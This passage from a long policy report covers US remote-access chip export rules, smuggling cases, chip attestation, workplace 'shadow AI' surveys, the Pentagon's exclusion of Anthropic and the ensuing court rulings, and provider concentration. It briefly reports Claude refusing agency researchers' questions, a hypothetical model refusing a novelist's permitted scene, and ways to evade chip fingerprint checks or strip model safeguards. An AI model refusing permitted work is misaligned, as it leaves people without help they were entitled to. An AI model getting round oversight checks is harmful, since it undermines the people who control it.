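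A separate part of the rule favours American cloud companies. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports each month. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Microsoft would still face the limit on renting to Chinese companies.

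BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed one. Congress has not passed the bill, though John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia seems to have had a similar limit in mind. Earlier in November, it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole,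 restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That is no longer enough, because a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips now reaches the threshold when it rents less than 8% of them to Chinese companies.

### What the threshold allows

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that exceeding 12 million units takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 334 B200s or four racks of the newer GB300. The table gives rough estimates of what 758 H100s can do, assuming each has 80 gigabytes of memory and reaches 40% of its peak speed in training with 16-bit numbers.

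| Task | 758 H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | About 10.6 years |
| Train a model with 10^25 operations | About 13 months |
| Train a model with 10^24 operations | About 39 days |
| Run GLM-5.2 | About 30 copies at once |

The threshold seriously hinders training a frontier model but hardly hinders running one. Removing a model's safeguards takes minutes and far fewer chips than training one. This fits the rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), of hindering the use of American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS has in mind, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and faster development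 of weapons of mass destruction. But the rule does not cover a criminal in Brazil who rents eight chips to run an uncensored model, or a Chinese company that rents the same number.

The rule also leaves gaps for larger customers. Most obviously, it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. This would give it 7,000 chips for serving customers or running small experiments, but it would struggle to use them for one large training run, because the chips in such a run must exchange data constantly. If the providers joined their data centres into one system, the rule would count the chips together.

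An exemption for product and content recommendation is harder to police. If the Chinese retailer used its 400 chips only to suggest products, the supplier could report the arrangement to BIS and would not need a licence. But a cloud company that rents out bare servers usually cannot see whether the retailer is also training a chatbot. Katten advises data centres to ask customers how they will use the chips and to write audit and termination rights into contracts. These precautions help the host vet customers and stop serving them if necessary, but do not by themselves let it see how the chips are used. Katten also finds that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that data centres serving recommendation systems will need a licence after 90 days.

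### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some Chinese buyers get chips by smuggling. The network the Justice Department broke up had smuggled at least 5,000 Nvidia chips, assuming each cost $30,000. By comparison, ChinaTalk estimates that the large clusters Chinese developers rent abroad are equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Prosecutors find only some of the smugglers, so one case is weak evidence of the total, but renting was much easier to do openly and on a large scale.

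The move to rented chips began years ago. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He also said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google.

US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of sending chips on to China. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, by Bloomberg's count from trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

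According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. YTL called reports that it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity. If the New York Times is right, this was remote access rather than smuggling, because the chips never left Malaysia. Whether it was legal at the time would then depend partly on how much of the computing power Alibaba used, and on whether BIS is right about its 2023 rule.

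Commerce put seven firms, including Megaspeed, on the Entity List on 23 November. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that this would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because the listing does not cover foreign-made goods and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the listing should cut Megaspeed off from them. This seems right, although Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made chips.

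The listing does not disable the chips Megaspeed already has, but Malaysia's response could have more effect on them. Its government said it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This is only advice, but a co-location company that follows it can cut power to the chips it hosts.

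The case also shows how hard it is to check ownership. In 2024 Megaspeed listed MSFusion, one of the Malaysian companies on the list, as a wholly owned subsidiary. The Business Times reports that by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company. MSFusion denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. A host that checked only the current register would have found the Cayman company and had to work out who was behind it. Even Commerce appears to have had trouble. It listed PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian, but Malaysia's investment agency has no record of the company and The Business Times describes it as Indonesian.

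### Did the controls hold back Chinese models?

ChinaTalk argues that access to chips matters a great deal. It estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the power suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

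The six-month estimate in ChinaTalk's title is plausible as rough arithmetic. If Chinese developers lost a third of their computing power, what remained would have to grow by half to make up the loss. If it doubled every 10 to 12 months, that would take six to seven months. But the estimate assumes strict enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, and recovery would be faster if developers found other chips.

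The controls may instead have changed how Chinese developers build their models. DeepSeek produced R1 under severe restrictions. If the accusations of distillation are right, developers also saved computing power by training on other models' outputs. No Chinese model in ChinaTalk's count used more than 10^26 operations in training, as one would expect from developers who are short of chips and careful with them.

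Both explanations could be true, and much of the evidence fits both. R1's success does not show that chips are unimportant, because DeepSeek might have built something better with more of them. The recent models are even weaker evidence of independence from American chips if their developers trained them on such chips abroad. The controls have probably limited the largest training runs, but Chinese developers still regularly release models that anyone can download. A better test will come after 17 February. If BIS enforces the rule and the next Chinese models arrive late, chips were the constraint. China's own proposed export licences could make the result harder to interpret, since they might keep finished models from foreign users.

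If the rule did add six months to the open-weight lag, which is now 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, defenders would have 10 to 13 months to repair their systems before an open-weight model matched the closed ones. This is the best safety argument for the rule. It depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish the best open-weight models and on no American company releasing comparable ones.

Restricting rentals may, however, reduce oversight. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia has a host that knows its account and can end its contract under American pressure. If the developer moves to Chinese-made chips at home, nobody outside China has that knowledge or control. It could also move to American chips in China, because in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales there of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would deny. An H200 in Shanghai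 gives its owner less computing power than a rented B200 but more privacy from foreign hosts.

### Models on ordinary computers

None of these controls applies to someone who runs a model at home. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed the same way, need about 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100 chips for the weights alone. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost $540,000.

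Most fraudsters, unlike an intelligence agency, cannot afford to run K3 on their own hardware, so controls on hosts could keep it away from many of the people who might misuse it. However, everyday misuse needs only much smaller models. The controls also weaken over time because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, and abilities that require a host this year may be available on a desktop computer in a few years.

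Restricting hosts can make running models locally more attractive. If every host had to check passports and store every request, a law firm might buy its own server to keep its documents confidential. That would reduce monitored use without stopping any misuse.

### Checks built into chips

The hardware controls that Gomes prefers would need chips that can report how people use them. To make these reports trustworthy, the manufacturer would put a secret key in each chip. The chip would sign its reports with the key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the reports came from a genuine chip. This process, called attestation, could cover the chip's location, the software it has loaded or how much work it has done.

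Location is the easiest of these to check. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a new request and gets a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in mainland China. Regular checks would reveal smuggling, although a chip that stopped replying might just be broken. They would not detect remote access, so if Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba in Johor, those chips would have passed every location test.

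Software is harder to control. A chip can compute a fingerprint of the model it has loaded, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so anyone could evade a list of forbidden models by fine-tuning one slightly. A list of permitted models would be much harder to evade, but the software firm that trains R1 on insurance letters would need approval for every new version. In effect, fine-tuning would require a licence, which would remove most of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

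Counting operations and recording which chips worked together would be more practical. Large training runs keep thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, so they would be difficult to disguise as small jobs. These records could help enforce a limit on training without revealing the data. They would do little to detect misuse, because a chip performs much the same arithmetic whether the model is writing malware or a poem.

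Governments could go further and require chips to renew a licence regularly to keep working. This would add enforcement to attestation, because the issuer could disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence.

Chips already in use would remain a problem for years. Some could receive the feature through a software update, but owners who wanted to avoid oversight would not install it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, half of all chips would lack it after one year and an eighth after three. The shrinking share of old chips would gradually constrain large training runs, which need many chips. It would barely affect misuse, because the old chips would still work and many uncensored models can run on a single server. Chips from manufacturers that refused to take part would also remain outside the system, and people with physical access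 to a chip could try to extract its key.

The privacy objection depends on what the chip reports. A monthly total of operations reveals little about a hospital's patients, but a record of every model and customer could reveal a company's plans. The same technology can protect privacy. Nvidia's H100 can already attest its own state, which lets customers verify that their data is protected from the cloud company. This helps the hospital but limits what the host can observe.

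A more serious objection to licences that expire is that they concentrate control. Whoever issues them could shut down hospitals, banks or laboratories in another country, and so could anyone who stole the means of issuing them. After the order on Fable 5, foreign buyers have reason to worry about giving the United States similar power over hardware they own. Some would probably buy Chinese chips instead. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip shuts down would make abuse less likely, but they would first have to agree on which uses justify a shutdown.

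## Approved-supplier lists in companies and government

Employers and government agencies usually have little say in how a developer supplies a model, but they can decide which models their own staff may use. Many keep a list of approved tools and forbid or discourage the rest. Companies do this mainly to protect confidential data, so their concerns differ from those of an authority that wants to prevent cyberattacks.

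### How a company enforces its list

Suppose the insurer approves one chatbot for its claims handlers. It buys business accounts under a contract that sets how long the supplier keeps requests and whether it may train on them. Staff sign in with their company login, so the insurer can check the records and cut off anyone who leaves. The insurer blocks the addresses of other chatbots on the office network and prevents staff from installing programs such as Ollama on company laptops. It may also add software to the laptops that stops staff from pasting customer records into a web page.

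All of these controls have gaps. Blocking sites by address doesn't stop a handler from using her personal account instead of her company account on the approved chatbot's site. Some suppliers let a company's network label its traffic so that the site accepts only company accounts, but someone has to set this up. Office software that the insurer approved years ago may gain an AI feature in an update. None of the controls covers the handler's own phone on a mobile network, so she can photograph a customer's letter and ask her personal chatbot for a reply.

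If she does, the chatbot's provider can still monitor her use, but the insurer, which knows whether she should have the letter, can't. The insurer's lack of visibility matters a great deal for privacy but less for malware or fraud, which the provider's filters are better able to catch.

### Surveys of unapproved use

In 2025, Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, and 69% suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited public AI tools. The survey doesn't measure what share of staff use them, because a leader can answer yes if only one employee does. If every company had 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 850 chance of breaking the rule, about 69% of companies would have at least one employee who broke it. The real share of staff could be that low or much higher.

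Gartner's figure also doesn't show that bans caused the use. A company may have banned chatbots because its staff were already pasting customer data into them. To find the effect of a ban, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without one.

Surveys of employees come closer to measuring the share of staff who use unapproved AI, which the industry calls "shadow AI", but most of the sponsors sell products or services that look more useful if such use is common. BlackFog, whose results appear in IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), sells software that prevents data leaks. 1Password, whose survey Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* summarises, sells tools for managing passwords and access. Lenovo, which sponsored the survey in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace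 workplace controls*, sells computers and IT services to companies. MarketingProfs reports a survey by Cybernews, a site that reviews security products. The career site Resume Now, whose survey HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes, has a less obvious interest in the result.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Using unapproved AI tools | 27% |
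| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers | Using AI without IT oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at organisations with more than 500 people | Using AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed adults in the US | Using AI tools for work that their employer had not approved | 59% |
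| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Using "personally sourced" AI tools for work | 76% |

Much of this variation probably comes from the wording. Employers may never have mentioned the tools that staff source personally, and 41% of Resume Now's respondents said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so they had no approved list to violate. Unapproved tools aren't necessarily forbidden either. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. Executives and senior managers had the highest rate of use, at 93%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. The share of staff who knowingly break an explicit ban is therefore likely to be well below the higher figures in the table.

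Network records can measure AI use without relying on what people admit. SOURCE // NEWS's *Enterprise AI Governance in 2026* cites a finding by Netskope, a security company that filters its customers' web traffic, that 47% of people who use generative AI at work still use tools outside their employer's control. The share of all staff must be lower, since this figure covers only AI users. Network records also miss personal phones, which makes them a poor test of a ban. If an employer blocked every chatbot and all its staff switched to their phones, its records would show no chatbot use.

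### Does an approved tool help?

Gomes would expect fewer people to go around a ban if their employer also supplied a good tool. Employees' survey answers support this. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* attributes unapproved use in Lenovo's survey partly to employers that supply neither tools nor training. But people who say they would accept a rule under better conditions don't always follow it when conditions improve.

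Approving one AI tool doesn't end the use of others. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 30% of companies had both a subscription and employees who regularly used personal tools. That is at least three-quarters of the companies with a subscription. Like Gartner's figure, these don't measure how many employees were involved.

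One reason staff use unapproved tools may be that the approved one is worse. Journal of Accountancy reports that company-approved tools commonly fall short of what employees need. Staff may also doubt the judgement of the people who chose the tool. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 72% of office professionals believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team managing it, based on a survey of 1,250 people at large companies commissioned by the software company PagerDuty. If a company licenses a mediocre chatbot and blocks better ones, it should expect many of its staff to keep using the better ones on their phones.

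None of these surveys compares employers that only ban tools with employers that also supply one. A large company could test the difference by blocking public chatbots in all its offices, giving an approved one to a random half of the offices, and then asking staff anonymously what they had used that week, including on their own phones. Until someone does this, the case for supplying a tool rests on common sense and on what employees say they would do. Supplying one is probably still worthwhile, because it also lets the employer see some of the use.

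### Bans on official devices

Governments impose similar rules on their own staff. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices in January 2025, and Australia removed it from government systems and devices a few days later. Both acted well before the US federal order of 2026.

When DeepSeek's app is banned on government devices, an official can still open it on a private phone, where anything typed into it faces the same risk. But a private phone usually holds no government files and has no connection to internal systems, so the official would have to copy the information deliberately. A device ban is therefore better at preventing accidental leaks than intentional ones. The ban is still worthwhile, especially since officials lose very little if they can use another chatbot.

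### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

In February 2026 US agencies began using some of the same methods against an American supplier, Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also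 believed that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Department of Homeland Security set out to block it with firewalls. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

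The department's reasons changed. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That claim conflicted with the court record, which shows that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude once it is on military systems. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department tests before use.

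Michael gave a simpler reason on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, so companies that build weapons for the department cannot use Claude for the work it needs. If so, that is a good reason not to buy Claude for weapons work, but the terms in the court record are looser than he suggested. They already allowed offensive cyber operations, and by the end of the negotiations Anthropic was insisting on only two limits. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's stricter commercial terms, which a contractor might have to accept.

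### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged his use of them in separate courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

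The government used the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), against DeepSeek. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. It based this partly on Claude's refusals when researchers at one agency asked it questions, and on an objection Anthropic had raised to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

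The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin concluded that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin's account of the incidents is more detailed. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation Michael complained about. Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier.

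The FASCSA designation remained in force in late November, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation and the related orders to agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

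According to Mondaq, military contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as an active requirement anyway, so a cautious contractor may well drop Claude before being told to.

The exclusion has been less complete than Trump's announcement suggested. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said only that it did not use Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for anything Anthropic refuses to do.

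Anthropic had told the court that the restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. At least one of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's preliminary injunction in March prevented much of the damage, and when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion.

### Who took over, and on what terms

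On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Not all eight are substitutes for Anthropic. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft supply computing infrastructure, while SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia supply models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already accepted terms that allow "any lawful use".

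OpenAI has described its terms in the most detail. It says it kept three limits of its own, which ExecutiveGov lists, and that it can enforce them better than Anthropic could under its earlier contract. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* with the court record's description of the arrangements for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users.

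| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot access | Only in the cloud |
| Filters and monitoring | A monitor scores the risk of requests, but cannot block them or show Anthropic the scores | OpenAI runs its own safety systems and has full discretion over them |
| Supplier's staff | Cannot see requests | Staff with security clearance are "in the loop" |
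| Uses ruled out | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Directing autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance; high-stakes automated decisions without human approval |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that could not see any requests with one that can see and block at least some of them. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting, but it could not enforce its limits because it had no way to tell whether anyone broke them. OpenAI's control over its safety systems gives it some power to refuse military requests, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

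OpenAI's limits may be less firm than they sound. A contract that allows any lawful use forbids autonomous weapons only as far as the law does, unless it adds restrictions of its own. OpenAI says that its assurance on such weapons rests partly on existing law and policy, which a government can change. Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, although he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes the department for releasing no meaningful information about contractual safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell how firm the limits are.

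Even less is known about oversight under the other agreements. The department said it would put the companies' technology to "lawful operational use", according to the German broadcaster DW. Reflection makes open-weight models. If the Pentagon runs one on its own machines, Reflection will know no more about how the military uses it than Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

### Staff and institutions

A claims handler can start using a model that isn't on her employer's list in a minute, without telling anyone. To switch suppliers, the Pentagon has to negotiate a contract, approve the new supplier and test its model, which leaves records. A company's ban can therefore lead employees to use banned models without its knowledge, while a government procurement ban mainly moves contracts from one known supplier to another.

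The difference is smaller in ordinary government offices than on classified networks, where people generally cannot bring phones into the room or reach a public chatbot from their desks. When the personnel office blocked Claude, its staff could still open the app on their own phones, as employees of an insurance company could. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the office's staff did so.

A government also has more power than most employers to decide how much its supplier can see. It could require the supplier, or an inspector from another part of the government, to keep and review logs of sensitive uses. Hegseth has so far used this power mainly to remove suppliers' restrictions. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every department contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

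## The power of the providers that remain

The Pentagon could insist on its own terms because several developers wanted its contracts. A small firm usually has to accept a developer's terms, and its main leverage is that it can switch to another provider. When an authority excludes a provider, the firm has fewer alternatives.

In the earlier example, A, B and C had 50, 20 and 30 units of use. The ban on C moved 15 of C's units to A and B and 10 to an offshore host, and the other 5 stopped. If A and B divide the 15 units in proportion to their size, A ends up with about 64% of the remaining use, B with 26% and the offshore host with 11%.

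Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The ban raises the score from 3,800 to about 4,850, equivalent to going from 2.6 equal-sized suppliers to 2.1.

The score rises most when the ban keeps use away from the offshore host. If all 30 of C's units had moved to A and B, or had stopped, the score would have been about 5,920. If all 30 had gone offshore, it would have stayed at 3,800, because the offshore host would have taken over C's share. An authority that keeps displaced use with monitored providers therefore also gives those providers more power.

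A and B can take over the whole lawful market while monitored use falls. Before the ban, permitted providers served all 100 units, and A and B served 70 of those. After the ban, A and B serve all 85 units that remain with permitted providers. If C monitored its users, monitored use has fallen from 100 units to 85. A survey of law-abiding companies would not show this drop, because all of them would be using A or B.

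The real market is less concentrated than the example. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. These shares give a score of about 2,840. Customers also move between providers, since by the same estimates OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage to the companies that depend on it. An approval requirement could keep each leader in place longer, because a new rival would need approval before it could take customers away.

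### Prices, defaults and values

A provider's most profitable price is c·e/(e − 1), where c is the cost of serving one more unit and e is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. In an invented example, a million tokens cost A $3 to serve. If e is 4, A's most profitable price is $4. If the ban removes a cheap alternative and e falls to 2.5, that price rises to $5. The increase would be smaller if B were nearly as good as A and trying to win A's customers.

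Providers also decide how long a model stays available. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3, including versions that customers have fine-tuned, to stop answering requests from other companies' software on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1.00 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2. Customers who were content with the old model had no say in the change. This isn't clear evidence of exploitation, because OpenAI gave six months' notice, the replacement is more capable, and another new OpenAI model costs less than GPT-5 mini did.

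Google's approach is easier to overlook. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains that from 1 December 2026 Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. An insurer that had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on claims letters could end up sending letters written by a model it had never tested, and nobody might notice because its software would keep working. An open-weight model on the insurer's own server would not change until the insurer changed it.

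The values that developers train into their models matter more when there are fewer models. If one provider's model refuses to help a novelist with a scene about suicide, the novelist can try another provider. If the only providers left all refuse, their refusal affects everyone who uses only approved models much as a law would, although no parliament has voted on it. Having many providers doesn't solve this if approval depends on how their models answer. China has hundreds of registered services, for example, and all of them have to refuse forbidden questions.

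### Errors that everyone shares

A person treated wrongly by one company's model can often try another company. If two insurers' models each wrongly reject 5% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same applicant only 0.25% of the time. If both insurers use A's model in the same way, that figure could be as high as 5%, in which case applying to the second insurer would be pointless.

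The ban has a similar effect on breakdowns. If each provider has an independent 2% chance per year of a serious fault, the average share of use affected is 2% both before and after the ban. However, the chance that faults affect more than 60% of use in the same year rises from about 0.08% to 2%, because a fault at A is now enough, whereas before the ban it also took a fault at B or C.

Excluding C could still reduce errors overall if C's model was much less reliable than the others. The number of models also matters less if they have the same faults, and a model trained on A's answers may have picked up A's mistakes. But a hospital can cope with an unreliable tool more easily if a nearby hospital uses a different one.

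The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a failure of this kind, caused by a government rather than a software fault. It was fairly mild because Anthropic's other models stayed available. It would have been much worse if customers had lacked a close substitute, or if the order had covered everything Anthropic sells.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Many companies buy access to a model and use it to build products that compete with the developer's own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service". Anthropic sells tools for programming, legal work and finance, so it could apply this clause to many of its customers. Google and OpenAI mainly forbid customers from developing competing models.

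Developers have used, or threatened to use, this power several times.

| When | Developer | Customer | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, a coding tool | OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it | Anthropic cut it off |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | It had compared Claude with GPT-5 before launching GPT-5 | Anthropic cut it off |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI, through Cursor | It was using Cursor to help develop its own model | Anthropic blocked it |
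| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor, a coding tool | SpaceX had bought it | OpenAI reversed its decision |

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and others. The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then.

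OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason for pulling its models from Cursor. It says that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission was about distillation. OpenAI also said it had to be able to account for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra. It acted so soon because its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

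Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so losing them would have been inconvenient but not disastrous.

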